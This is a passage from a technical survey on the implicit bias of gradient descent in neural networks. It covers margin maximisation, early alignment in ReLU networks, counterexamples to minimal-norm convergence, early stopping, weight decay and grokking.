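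| Scaled β | ℓ1 norm above minimum | Loss from α = 0.1 | Loss from α = 1 | Loss from α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.394, 0.803) | 19.7% | 0.98 | 0.14 | 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| (0.097, 0.952) | 4.8% | 0.14 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁶ |
| (0.010, 0.995) | 0.5% | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁶ | 10^(−868,589) |

With an initial scale of α = 0.1, the classifier comes within five per cent of the smallest ℓ1 norm almost as soon as training begins. With α = 10, it is still close to the ℓ2 solution even when the loss has fallen to 10⁻⁸⁷.

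With several training points, the formula becomes β = 2α² sinh(Xᵀν), where ν_k is proportional to the accumulated gradient weight of point k, with the sign of its label. Let γ be the margin of β, and divide β by γ to get a classifier β̂ with margin one. Then

arcsinh(γβ̂_i/(2α²)) = (Xᵀν)_i.

The left side is the derivative of the regression penalty Q_α with α²/γ in place of α², and γ differs from ln(1/ε) by at most ln n. So β̂ nearly satisfies the conditions for minimising that penalty among classifiers with margin at least one. The remaining condition is that ν_k be negligible for every point k whose margin is larger than γ. This condition can fail because ν_k includes contributions from earlier in training, when point k may have been among the hardest to classify.

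Moroshko and colleagues therefore assume that the points which end up with larger margins are already clearly ahead when training leaves the kernel regime. For depth D the relevant ratio is α^D/ln(1/ε). They let α go to infinity and ε to zero together and proved that:

- if the ratio goes to infinity, training maximises the ℓ2 margin, even without the extra assumption;
- if it approaches a positive constant, training minimises the intermediate penalty with that constant as its scale;
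- if it goes to zero, training maximises the ℓ1 margin.

The simulations used three points in three dimensions. On a dataset that satisfied the assumption, the classifiers followed the predicted path from the ℓ2 to the ℓ1 solution when α was large. Starting from α = 100, they left the ℓ2 solution only when the loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. Even from α = 1, they didn't get close to the ℓ1 solution until the loss reached 10⁻⁴³⁴. When the hardest points changed during training, the path deviated from the prediction even for very large α.

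At depth two, getting within relative error δ of the ℓ1 limit can require ln(1/ε) to be of order α²e^(1/δ), so ε must be doubly exponentially small in 1/δ. With more layers, a polynomial in 1/δ replaces e^(1/δ). But a deeper network trained indefinitely approaches a stationary point for Σ|β_i|^(2/D), which need not have the smallest ℓ1 norm. In simulations at depth three, classifiers trained from large initial weights first followed the path towards the ℓ1 solution and then turned away from it.

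Ordinary gradient descent cannot reach such losses in practice. For a network with one hidden layer, Lyu and Li proved that the loss falls like 1/(t log t), so a loss of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ takes roughly 10⁹⁸ units of time. Moroshko and colleagues divided each gradient by the current loss to speed up the descent. Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, and trained a convolutional network on images of digits to a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ in 9,000 passes through the data. Its normalised margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³, compared with 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ at a constant learning rate.

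Computer arithmetic also limits how far training can go. As *Contextures* (2025) notes for a linear model trained on six images of digits, a very small loss eventually rounds to zero and training halts. In double precision this happens at a loss near 10⁻³²⁴, where ln(1/ε) is about 745. At that point, the ℓ1 norm in the one-point example with α = 1 is still about 2.6 per cent above its minimum.

In regression, the labels fix the size of the final function, so only smaller initial weights can bring a diagonal network to the ℓ1 solution. In classification at depth two, training eventually reaches the ℓ1 solution from any initial scale α. For a ReLU network, the starting mass c² should be compared with ln(1/ε), because the network needs a mass of at least order ln(1/ε) to reach a loss of ε. A network with c = 10 starts with a mass of order 100, while ln(1/ε) is only about 9 at a loss of 10⁻⁴,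 so its neurons need not have moved far by then.

### Margins after a finite time

Two papers from 2026 prove results about training before the limit. Bao showed that a linear classifier aligns roughly with the maximum-margin direction long before it aligns closely. If every input has length at most one and the best linear margin is γ, the cosine between the classifier's direction and the maximum-margin direction reaches about √γ in the early phase. The classical guarantee for the perceptron, an older training rule, is γ. For a margin of 0.04, the two values are 0.2 and 0.04. This early alignment is weak, and reducing the remaining gap to a small δ takes time exponential in 1/√δ.

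Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, found the same slowness in a network of two ReLU neurons,

h(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂),

trained on the points −1 and 1, whose labels equal their positions. The best decision boundary is at zero, as far as possible from both points. Gradient descent soon leaves each neuron active on only one point. From then on w₁ and b₁ rise by equal amounts, so w₁ − b₁ stays constant, and so does w₂ + b₂. The boundary lies at

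(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches half the sum of the two constants, while the denominator grows like ln t. So the boundary approaches zero at a rate of exactly 1/ln t for almost every starting point.

With He's initialisation the biases start at zero, so the boundary also starts at zero, its best position. Training then moves it away and brings it back very slowly. In about a tenth of successful runs, the numerator of the ratio that gives the boundary's position approaches an absolute value of at least one. Bringing the boundary within 0.01 of zero then requires a denominator of about 100, which takes about e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, units of training time. Halving the initial weights halves the numerator and reduces the time to about 10²².

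## When small initial weights do not give the minimal norm

With orthogonal inputs, an error on one training point changes a neuron's output only on that point. Most real inputs are correlated, so fitting one point also changes the outputs on others. Boursier and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that small initial weights would still lead to the minimal norm. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) gives counterexamples among datasets that a single neuron can fit.

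### One teacher neuron

The labels in their setting are y_i = σ(v·x_i), where the teacher v is a unit vector. Every input lies within 45 degrees of v, so all labels are positive and any two inputs have a positive inner product. The inputs span the whole space, and training starts from small balanced weights.

As on orthogonally separable data, moving a neuron towards one input also moves it towards the others. A neuron with a positive output weight that starts active on at least one point therefore becomes active on all of them early in training. These neurons all turn towards the same direction, D = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i. Neurons with negative output weights turn away from the data until they are inactive on every point, and then stop moving.

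This removes the exponential width requirement of the orthogonal case. Training needs only one positive neuron that is active on at least one point at initialisation. With m randomly initialised neurons, the probability of having such a neuron is at least 1 − (3/4)^m, or 99.7 per cent for 20 neurons.

The aligned neurons then grow together, and as a group they act like one linear neuron with weight vector s = Σ a_j w_j. The force on the group is

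D = H(v − s), where H = (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ.

At first s is close to zero and D is close to Hv, which usually points in a different direction from v. The group must therefore turn as it grows. It first fits the components of v along the eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues. Most of the proof shows that the group stays together. Chistikov and colleagues construct a region that s cannot leave, and show that inside it the angles between the neurons never increase.

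Training reaches zero loss. As α goes to zero, the trained network approaches one whose non-zero neurons all point along v. In this limit, the matrix of input weights has rank one, the lowest rank that can fit the data, and the network computes the teacher's function exactly.

The proof requires an initial scale that is polynomially small in the number of neurons m and exponentially small in the number of data points n. With four points and 200 neurons, the scale would have to be below 10⁻²⁸⁷ even in the most favourable case. Chistikov and colleagues ran experiments with 200 neurons in 4 to 1,024 dimensions, using scales down to about 10⁻⁸. The largest angle between active neurons at the end of training shrank with the scale, as the theorem predicts.

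### Why three neurons can have a smaller norm than one

The limiting network has a total mass of one, and it may seem that no network could fit the teacher's labels with less. An example from Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues shows otherwise. The teacher is v = (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the inputs are the unit vectors

x_1 = (1, 0, 0), x_2 = (8, −4, 1)/9 and x_3 = (8, 4, 1)/9,

with labels 0.8, 7/9 and 7/9.

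The unit vector p = (0, −1, 4)/√17 is perpendicular to x_1 and x_3. Subtracting a small multiple ζp from the teacher therefore leaves its outputs on x_1 and x_3 unchanged, and it lowers the output on x_2. It also shortens the teacher by about ζ cos∠(p, v), or 0.58ζ.

A second neuron has to restore the missing output on x_2. The vector ζp would do this, but its length is ζ, which is more than the first neuron saved. A shorter vector also works, because the ReLU makes the second neuron output zero on x_3 whenever its inner product with x_3 is negative. The vector q = (0, 1, 4)/√17 is perpendicular to x_1 and x_2. Removing the component of ζp along q therefore changes only the inner product with x_3, which becomes negative, and reduces the length to ζ sin∠(p, q), or 0.47ζ. Together, the changes to the two neurons reduce the mass by about 0.11ζ.

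Making the same exchange for x_3 and choosing the best ζ gives the minimal-norm network. It has one neuron of mass 0.915 and two of mass 0.038, for a total of about 0.991.

Chistikov and colleagues found the general condition for datasets with n = d. Each training point has a direction, like p for x_2, along which only the output on that point changes. Divide the points into two non-empty groups. Let p now be any combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the directions belonging to one group, and let q be any such combination from the other. If

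cos∠(p, q) < sin∠(p, v)

for every possible choice, the rank-one networks are exactly the minimal-norm interpolators. If some choice reverses the inequality, none of them has minimal norm. In the example, the two sides are 0.88 and 0.81. For orthogonal inputs p and q are perpendicular, so the left side is zero and the condition holds. It also holds for two correlated points in a plane, because p and q then form an obtuse angle.

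Training does not reach the lower-norm network because early alignment turns neurons away from the directions that network uses. The lower-norm network has two small neurons that are each active on only one training point, but during training every positive neuron that is active on at least one point turns until it is active on all three. The group starts growing about 4.5 degrees from x_1 and turns another 32 degrees to reach v, leaving no neurons in the other directions.

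The norms here differ by less than one per cent, but the predictions can differ more. On the input (0, 0, 1), the teacher outputs 0.6 and the minimal-norm network outputs about 0.46. Since the labels came from the teacher, the network with the larger norm is the correct one.

### Weight decay and the missing directions

Weight decay shrinks all weights at a constant relative rate, which for gradient descent amounts to adding a penalty λ|θ|² to the loss. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues proved that a small penalty still does not lead training to the minimal norm for inputs close to those in the example, in any dimension d ≥ 3 with n = d.

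The theorem shows that gradient flow ends at a network that computes a single neuron, slightly different from the teacher, and does not minimise the penalised loss. This holds at every width of two or more, with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m, if the initial scale α is small enough and λ is at most a constant times α^ε, where ε is any fixed number up to 1/2.

As on orthogonal data, the penalty shortens neurons without changing their direction. In wide networks, the endpoint is usually a saddle point of the penalised loss. The penalty drives the inactive neurons to zero. Giving them a small length in suitable directions would lower the penalised loss, but gradient flow does not do this. The theorem does not cover a penalty that stays fixed while α shrinks.

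The accompanying experiment used 100 neurons in five dimensions, with λ = 10⁻⁵. It measured complexity by the effective rank of the input weights, a version of matrix rank that can take fractional values. With large initial weights, the network fitted the data after around 1,000 passes through it, but the effective rank stayed at about five until about ten million passes, and only then fell. With small initial weights, the effective rank fell within the first 1,000 passes and stayed low.

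Small initial weights led to a larger final norm than large ones did, the opposite of what we would expect from a preference for low norm. They led to one neuron direction and a squared norm close to 2, the teacher's value, whereas large initial weights led to the three directions of the minimal-norm network. The change occurred between α = 1/16 and α = 1/64, where runs with different random data and weights ended with different numbers of directions. The corresponding values of c are about 0.6 and 0.16, so the switch was again somewhat below c = 1.

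### Three points that training cannot fit

Losing directions can also prevent a network from fitting its data at all. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* proves this for three points whose labels form a V. For example, inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1 meet its conditions when each input also has a constant coordinate for the bias. Two ReLU neurons are enough to fit these points, one for each arm of the V.

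From small balanced weights, every positive neuron that is active on at least one point turns towards

D = (1/3) Σ y_i x_i = (0, 0.7),

which represents a constant function. The group is active on all three points, so it behaves linearly on them and grows until it reaches the least-squares line. Here that line is the constant 0.7. The remaining errors are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3, and the loss stops at 0.09.

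To see why training cannot continue, consider another neuron whose outputs on the three points, before multiplication by its output weight, are s_1, s_2 and s_3. With a positive output weight, it grows if

0.3s_1 − 0.6s_2 + 0.3s_3 > 0,

and with a negative one it grows if this sum is negative. A ReLU neuron is a convex function and the second point lies midway between the others, so s_2 is at most the average of s_1 and s_3. The sum is therefore never negative, and no negative neuron can grow. A positive neuron with its kink between the outer points could grow, but none is left. Every positive neuron is now active on all three points, where the sum is zero, or on none of them.

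Making the network wider does not help, because the result holds whenever c is below a threshold that depends on the data but not on m, so it also holds in the mean-field limit. This is consistent with Chizat and Bach's 2018 theorem on global minima, which assumes differentiable neurons. A data point exerts only a weak force on a differentiable neuron that is barely active on it, so the neuron may take arbitrarily long to turn, and an infinitely wide network always keeps some neurons in every direction. With ReLU, the full force applies as soon as the neuron becomes active on the point, so whole ranges of directions can lose all their neurons within a bounded time.

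The result also requires each output weight to start at least as large in absolute value as the norm of the neuron's input weight vector. Without this condition, some output weights change sign during early alignment, which preserves enough directions to fit the three points. But on another dataset, an unbalanced network still got stuck, ending up equivalent to five neurons when fitting the data required eight. With leaky ReLU neurons, some neurons turn arbitrarily slowly, and the threshold for failure on the three points then depends on the width.

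### When failing to fit helps

In the V example, the network misses a pattern in the labels. If the labels are noisy, however, failing to fit them exactly can improve predictions. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied labels of the form

y_i = β·x_i + noise.

If n is at least of order d³ log d, training from small weights provably ends near the least-squares fit at any width. Even a network with far more neurons than training points then fails to interpolate.

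With more data, neurons can align towards fewer directions. During early alignment, the force on a neuron is the average of y_i x_i over the points where it is active. As the number of points n grows, this average approaches its expected value for every neuron direction at once, with an error of order √(d log n/n). For symmetrically distributed inputs, only two directions then remain, one for positive neurons and one for negative neurons. By contrast, when the n points are orthogonal, the number of possible directions grows like 2ⁿ.

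The final network computes

σ(β₊·x) − σ(−β₋·x),

where β₊ is the least-squares fit to the points with β·x_i ≥ 0 and β₋ is the fit to the rest. The two fits are nearly equal, so the function is almost linear. Its expected squared error on new data exceeds that of the true linear function by an amount of order d/n, which vanishes as the training set grows. An interpolator has to fit the noise as well, and in fixed dimension its excess error does not vanish.

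The theorem relies on several artificial assumptions. No input may be nearly perpendicular to β, the input coordinates must be nearly uncorrelated with similar variances, and each output weight must start at least twice as large as the length of its neuron's input weight vector. Boursier and Flammarion dropped the first and last assumptions in their experiments, where they trained a network of 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs in five dimensions, starting from c ≈ 0.003. With fewer than about 3,000 training points, the network interpolated and its test error was much higher than that of least squares. With more points, it stopped interpolating and its test error was only slightly higher.

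More neurons also aligned with the least-squares direction when there were more data points. The share whose cosine with that direction exceeded 0.9 in absolute value rose from 31 per cent with 500 points to 91 per cent with 5,000. The few neurons that did not align grew later and fitted some individual points, which explains the small remaining difference from least squares.

Large training steps can also prevent interpolation, because some interpolators are unstable under them. They cannot be the only cause here, since the networks still failed to interpolate at very small learning rates. Whether failing to interpolate improves predictions depends on what the remaining neurons can represent. Two opposite neurons can represent a linear target, so in this setting they miss only the noise, but on the V they miss part of the pattern.

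### No single penalty for all datasets

For diagonal linear networks, training minimises a known function of the coefficients. Vardi and Shamir (2020) proved in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that, even for a single ReLU neuron, no explicit function of the weights can be chosen before seeing the data so that training always ends at the interpolator that minimises it.

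The difficulty comes from the flat part of the ReLU. For a strictly increasing activation such as the leaky ReLU, fitting a label fixes the value of w·x_i. The weights that fit the data are then the solutions of linear equations, and training a single neuron ends at the solution nearest to the starting weights, as in linear regression. For a ReLU, a label of zero requires only that w·x_i be at most zero. A point affects the weights only while it is active, so the final weights depend on when each point became inactive. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* that three points in three dimensions are enough for a counterexample.

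This rules out an exact rule for all datasets but allows an approximate one. A single neuron travels at most twice the distance from its starting point to the nearest interpolator, so if its initial weights are very small, its final norm is at most about twice the minimum. Vardi and Shamir proved a similar impossibility result for networks with one hidden layer. In general, such a function can capture only one property of the weights, the balance between layers.

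Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled out a different class of explanations in matrix factorisation. The earlier 4 × 4 counterexample concerned the nuclear norm, while theirs applies to every norm. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix M has known entries M₁₂ = M₂₁ = 1 and M₂₂ = 0, and M₁₁ is missing. Setting M₁₁ = 0 gives a completion with nuclear norm 2. If training starts from a product matrix with a positive determinant, the determinant stays positive, so

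M₁₁M₂₂ > M₁₂M₂₁.

As training fits the known entries, the right side approaches 1 and M₂₂ approaches 0. The missing entry must then grow without bound, and every norm of M grows with it. The ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger goes to zero, so M becomes close to rank one relative to its size.

The argument holds even without divergence. If the known zero is replaced by 0.01, gradient flow from such a start can fit the data only with M₁₁ at least 100, although a completion with nuclear norm 2 still exists. Minimising a norm therefore cannot explain the implicit bias of matrix factorisation in general. A bias towards low rank would explain this example and the single-teacher result for ReLU networks, but Chistikov and colleagues cite a proof by Timor, Vardi and Shamir that gradient flow has no such bias in ReLU networks with several outputs, even on small datasets.

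Leaky ReLU networks may not reach the minimal norm in classification, even though their neurons respond to every training point. For symmetric, linearly separable data, Lyu and colleagues showed that a network with two leaky neurons has three possible limiting directions. One uses both neurons and has the largest margin. The other two each use one neuron, and with a leaky slope of 0.1, their normalised margin is 18 per cent of the maximum.

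Training from small initial weights usually avoids the single-neuron directions, but this relies on symmetry. With the three added points mentioned earlier, training can end at a linear classifier even though a non-linear one would have a larger margin, so starting from small weights does not always maximise the margin.

### Random inputs in high dimension

Random inputs in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. For such inputs, Lai and colleagues proved an approximate version of the orthogonal result for networks with one or two ReLU neurons. They fixed the output weights at ±1 and trained only the input weights, so the norm in their result is the sum of the |w_j|².

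For inputs whose coordinates are independent with variance one, the theorem requires d to be at least of order n². The labels can be arbitrary, provided their absolute values are bounded above and away from zero. Each neuron must start small and active on every training point, and the step size must be of order 1/d. With high probability, the positive neuron then fits all the positive labels and becomes inactive on the points with negative labels. In the two-neuron network, the negative neuron fits all the negative labels and becomes inactive on the points with positive labels.

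With labels of order one, the distance between the trained positive neuron and its minimal-norm counterpart is of order

√(n₋/d),

where n₋ is the number of negative labels. This is both an upper and a lower bound, so the trained network is close to the minimal norm but does not reach it exactly. The exception is a single positive neuron with only positive labels, which does reach it.

The distance and the minimal norm both shrink as d grows. Fitting n₊ positive labels of size one on nearly orthogonal inputs of length √d requires a neuron of length about √(n₊/d). For balanced labels, the distance is therefore a roughly constant fraction of the minimal norm, however large d is.

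The size of that fraction depends on the step size η. Before the first step, the positive neuron is active on every negatively labelled point. The step changes its inner product with each of these inputs to about −ηd times the size of the label. The neuron is then inactive on these points, so the components along them remain in its weights. If ηd = 0.1 and the labels are ±1 in equal numbers, the leftover components have a combined length of about 10 per cent of the minimal norm and add about 1 per cent to the squared norm. With exactly orthogonal inputs, gradient flow would stop each inner product at zero and leave no such error.

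The assumption that neurons start active on every point is restrictive. In simulations with a random start, when the single neuron started inactive on a positively labelled point, it stayed inactive there, so training reached only a local minimum. Lai and colleagues extended their theorem to more than two neurons only when different neurons start active on separate sets of points.

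## Ordinary scales, long training and practical networks

The minimal-norm theorems apply in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero, but practical networks start from weights of ordinary size. For diagonal networks, the penalty Q_α applies at every initialisation scale. For ReLU networks at a fixed c, theorists have only a static penalty that resembles training and some bounds for training that stops early. They know more about long training, where weight decay or noise can keep reducing the norm after the network has fitted its data.

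### Penalising distance from the starting weights

In the mean-field limit, a network is a distribution ρ of magnified neurons (A, W), which starts from a distribution ρ_c of size c. Neumayer, Chizat and Unser (2023), in *On the Effect of Initialization*, proposed a substitute for gradient flow at every c. Among all distributions that fit the data, they take the one that minimises

W₂²(ρ, ρ_c),

the smallest mean squared distance that neurons must travel to turn ρ_c into ρ. (W₂ is the Wasserstein distance.) As c varies, the minimisers trace out what they call the scaling path.

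Expanding the square shows where the path begins and ends. If a neuron starts at cz⁰ and ends at z, its squared distance is

|z|² − 2c z·z⁰ + c²|z⁰|².

The last term has the same mean for every ρ. For small c, the first term dominates. Its mean over the neurons is the sum of squared weights, |θ|², so the path leads to a minimal-norm interpolator. For large c, movements of order 1/c are enough to fit the data, and the output is almost linear in these movements. If the initial output is also zero, the path leads to the tangent kernel fit.

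Neumayer and colleagues proved that the fitted function changes continuously with c between these limits. The problem is also convex in ρ, but not in the weights. The continuity theorem assumes the starting distribution has a density, which excludes exactly balanced weights.

If the z⁰ have mean squared length one, the middle term is at most 2c|θ|, so its size relative to |θ|² is at most 2c/|θ|. The scaling path therefore comes close to minimal norm without exponentially small weights. This rate may be too optimistic for gradient flow, since in diagonal networks the nearest-weights penalty approached its limit much faster than the penalty that training minimises.

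### How well the path matches gradient descent

To compare the two, Neumayer and colleagues fitted ten points in a square, labelled ±1. They trained 125,000 balanced neurons by gradient descent from several values of c, which here is the length of a whole magnified neuron. They then computed each trained network's penalty with an approximate distance, multiplying its square by 1 + c² so that it stays finite for large c.

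| c | Smallest penalty found | Penalty after gradient descent | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75.0 | 93.6 | 25% |
| 1 | 126 | 153 | 21% |
| 10 | 727 | 950 | 31% |
| 24 | 338 | 574 | 70% |
| 66 | 279 | 287 | 3% |

For large c, the functions from the two methods looked very similar. They differed clearly only for small c.

At c = 0.1 the penalty is within a few per cent of |θ|², so it can serve as a measure of the norm. By this measure, the network that started from c = 0.1 ended with a larger norm than the one that started from c = 0.33 (93.6 against 84.4).

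The smallest |θ|² that fits these points is about 75, and the network starts with |θ|² = c². The two are equal at c ≈ 9, so we should expect the boundary between the regimes to be roughly there for these data. As in matrix completion, the boundary depends on the size of the target.

The scaling path fits the data by construction, and it always approaches minimal norm as c goes to zero. Gradient flow is not guaranteed to do either, as the V-shaped labels and the example with one teacher neuron showed. Early alignment causes both failures, and the scaling path does not account for it.

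### Stopping early

The norm of a network cannot grow arbitrarily fast during training. Acciaio, Heiss and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of Large Neural Networks via Mean-Field Formulation*, proved that after training for a time T,

|θ(T)|² ≤ e^T (|θ(0)|² + L(0) − L(T)),

where L is now a function of time. They assume bounded inputs, a smooth convex loss and a bounded activation function with a bounded derivative. An ordinary ReLU is unbounded, so they replace it with one that levels off at a fixed height.

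If the weights θ move with velocity v, |θ|² changes at the rate 2θ·v, which is at most |θ|² + |v|². Under gradient flow, the integral of |v|² over time equals the total decrease in the loss. Combining these two facts proves the bound.

The factor e^T comes from the first step and is avoidable. The distance the weights travel is the integral of |v|, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most the square root of T times the integral of |v|². Hence

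|θ(T)| ≤ |θ(0)| + √(T(L(0) − L(T))).

For example, suppose a wide balanced network with c = 1 is trained on 200 orthonormal points, half labelled +1 and half −1. Then |θ(0)|² = 2 and the loss starts near 1/2. At T = 20, the first bound allows |θ|² to be about 10⁹, while the second allows only about 21. Fitting these labels exactly requires |θ|² to be at least 40, so by the second bound no such network can do so before T ≈ 48.

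Acciaio and colleagues also connect early stopping to the distance used in the scaling path. For small T, they show that the stopped network nearly minimises

L(ρ) + W₂²(ρ, ρ₀)/(2T),

where ρ₀ is the starting distribution. A later stop then corresponds to a weaker penalty on movement. But the theorem allows an error of order T, and in a short time T training lowers the loss only by an amount of order T. The same argument gives the same guarantee for a network that has not trained at all. In their experiment, gradient descent and an approximate minimiser of a similar penalty moved the weights by similar distances, which they describe as supportive but not definitive.

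By another theorem, if gradient flow runs without a time limit and converges to a perfect fit, then no other perfect fit is closer to the start, in a distance that weights each step by the size of the loss gradient. With the squared loss, this does not rule out any perfect fit in an infinitely wide network, because all of them are equally far from the start. The gradient is zero at every perfect fit, so a path that passes only through perfect fits has length zero, and such a path joins any two of them. Along the path, one set of neurons can fade out while another fades in, with the outputs on the training points unchanged. Which perfect fit gradient flow reaches from a fixed c remains an open question.

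### Learning first and overfitting later

With noisy labels, the best network may appear long before training fits the data. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied labels that depend on one hidden direction u of a Gaussian input:

y = φ(u·x) + noise.

The network is an average of m neurons whose input weights have length one and whose output weights all start at a₀. Setting a₀ to order one gives the mean-field scaling, while order √m gives a lazy start. The number of training points grows in proportion to md, so wider networks are also trained on more data.

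From a mean-field start, their analysis finds three stages:

- In a time of order one, the neurons turn towards u. Training error and test error fall together.
- Until a time of order m, the test error stays roughly constant while the output weights slowly grow.
- From a time of order m, the network starts to fit the noise. Training error goes to zero, test error rises, and the neurons lose most of their alignment with u.

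At the end of the third stage, the test error is that of a kernel method. Montanari and Urbani call this loss of alignment "feature unlearning".

The slow stage exists because fitting noise requires a large norm. With this much data, the average size of an output weight must reach order √m, which takes time of order m from a mean-field start. A lazy start already has output weights of this order, so the network can fit noise much sooner. The network then first learns the best linear approximation to φ, and afterwards fits individual labels without learning more about u.

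These results come from applying methods of statistical physics to a version of the problem that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. Simulations of actual networks in 200 dimensions agreed well with the predictions. Montanari and Urbani also proved some of this directly. From a mean-field start with a bounded activation function, the gap between test and training error is at most of order (1 + t)²/√m, so it stays small while t is much less than m^(1/4). The physics calculation predicts that overfitting starts much later, when t is of order m.

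The initial scale also affects the final norm. Output weights that start small grow until they are about large enough for gradient flow to fit the data, then stop growing. Weights that start above that threshold barely change, so the network keeps its larger norm. Even the smaller norm does not prevent overfitting, because any interpolator fits the noise. The best time to stop training is at the end of the first stage. At a fixed ratio of data to parameters, wider networks overfit later.

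### Weight decay after the fit

Without noise in the labels, longer training can have the opposite effect. In grokking, a network fits its training set quickly but predicts badly on new data for a long time, and then its test error falls while its training error stays near zero. Power and colleagues named the phenomenon in 2022, after observing it in a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

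Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, explain how weight decay can cause such a delay. Gradient flow becomes

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ,

with a small λ. At first the loss gradient is much larger than λθ, so training follows almost the same path as without weight decay. Near a perfect fit the loss gradient almost vanishes, and the pull towards the origin begins to matter. Part of that pull would spoil the fit, and the loss pushes back against it. The rest moves the weights along the set of perfect fits, towards smaller norm. This motion has a speed of order λ, so it takes a time of order 1/λ.

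The linear example from the first section shows both phases. With the single training point x = (1, 0), label 1 and starting weights (0, 5), the first weight approaches 1 within a few units of time. The second weight is 5e^(−λt), which takes about 4,600 units of time to fall to 0.05 when λ = 0.001. Until then, the network fits the training point almost perfectly but makes large predictions on the input (0, 1).

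Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir proved this description for general smooth losses as λ goes to zero. They assume that training without weight decay stays bounded and converges to a smooth surface of local minima, and that near this surface the loss rises at least quadratically in every direction off it. The slow phase always reduces the norm, but it is guaranteed only to approach points that satisfy the first-order conditions for least norm on the surface. These points may not have the least norm.

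They illustrated the theorem with a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three, with half of its entries known. The model was a product of two matrices with inner dimension 10, initialised with Gaussian weights of size one, and λ was 0.001. By time 1, the model fitted the known entries, but its matrix had many large singular values. The surplus ones began to shrink from about time 100, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix.

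The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, because they are not smooth, but one ReLU network behaved similarly. It had 100 neurons and initial weights of size 2, so c was 20, far inside the lazy regime. It was trained on ten points from a curve made of three ReLU neurons. By about time 1 it fitted the points with a complicated curve, and by about time 10⁵ its norm was much lower and its curve had few kinks. The same order of events occurred in the earlier effective-rank experiment. But weight decay cannot create a missing activation pattern, so on orthogonal inputs a network without a suitable neuron does not reach the minimal norm, however long it trains.

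In regression, gradient flow without weight decay stops once the loss is zero, so it cannot produce a late fall in the norm. In classification the loss never reaches zero, and grokking can occur without weight decay. According to earlier work that Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir review, it then tends to come much later and be less sharp than with weight decay.

### Noise in training

Random noise in the gradients can also move a network along the set of perfect fits, if the noise continues after the network fits the data. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from estimating each gradient on a few randomly chosen examples. In regression, this noise disappears at a perfect fit because the error on every example is zero. Adding fresh noise to the labels at each step keeps the gradients noisy. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir cite a 2022 result by Vivien and colleagues that this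 movement leads diagonal linear networks to sparse solutions.

In 2021, Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli studied wide ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs, trained with noise and a norm penalty. The distribution of neurons converges to the unique minimiser of a free energy, which adds an entropy term to the penalised loss, so the final distribution does not depend on the initial weights. When the noise is very small, the learned function is piecewise linear, with at most three kinks between neighbouring training inputs. The least-norm functions in one dimension are also piecewise linear.

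Noise and weight decay therefore weaken the link between initial scale and the function the network finally learns. If training lasts long enough, the starting weights may mainly affect how long the network takes to become simple.

### Which norm, and how much it matters

Even if we know that training ends at an interpolator of least norm, we still need to know quite precisely which norm. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, for noiseless linear regression with far more input variables than training points. They mix the ℓ1 norm with a small contribution from the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute coefficient), and a parameter κ sets the strength of the mixture.

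In the limit of large problems, every solution in this family fits the training data. The solution recovers a sparse target exactly when κ is below 1, but predicts no better than a model with all coefficients zero when κ is above 1. A small change in the norm near κ = 1 can therefore greatly change the prediction error without affecting the training error.

They also ask how much test error falls as a model moves from a nearly perfect fit to a perfect one. For this they use the norms

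(Σ|β_i|^r)^(1/r), with r between 1 and 2.

If the target is sparse enough and there are many more inputs than training points, the final stage of fitting improves prediction, and more so for smaller r, even with noisy labels. But with noise, exact fitting makes predictions worse at both ends of the range, r = 1 and r = 2, so an ℓ1 bias alone does not prevent interpolation from harming prediction.

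Kur and colleagues tested these predictions in diagonal linear networks by varying the initial scale, since smaller initial weights bring the penalty Q_α closer to the ℓ1 norm. They used 10,000 inputs, 2,000 training points and slight noise, and trained by gradient descent on the square root of the mean squared error. With 2 per cent of the true coefficients non-zero, test error fell more in the last stretch of fitting when the initial weights were smaller. In a second test, they fixed the scale at about α = 0.16 in the notation used here and varied the sparsity of the target. The late fall in test error was larger for sparser targets.

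The path of training mattered as well as its endpoint. A network whose training was stopped early closely matched regression with the penalty Q_α when the strength of the penalty was tuned to the stopping time. This match is experimental, and a theoretical account of it is left to future work.

### Transformers and image classifiers

Kur and colleagues also trained transformers on modular arithmetic and multiplied the output by a factor. Averaged over five runs, test error fell more in the last stretch of fitting when the factor was smaller. Smaller initial weights had the same effect in the diagonal networks. They also report that Kunin and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues, in separate 2024 studies, shortened the delay before grokking in transformers by rescaling outputs or making the layers unbalanced.

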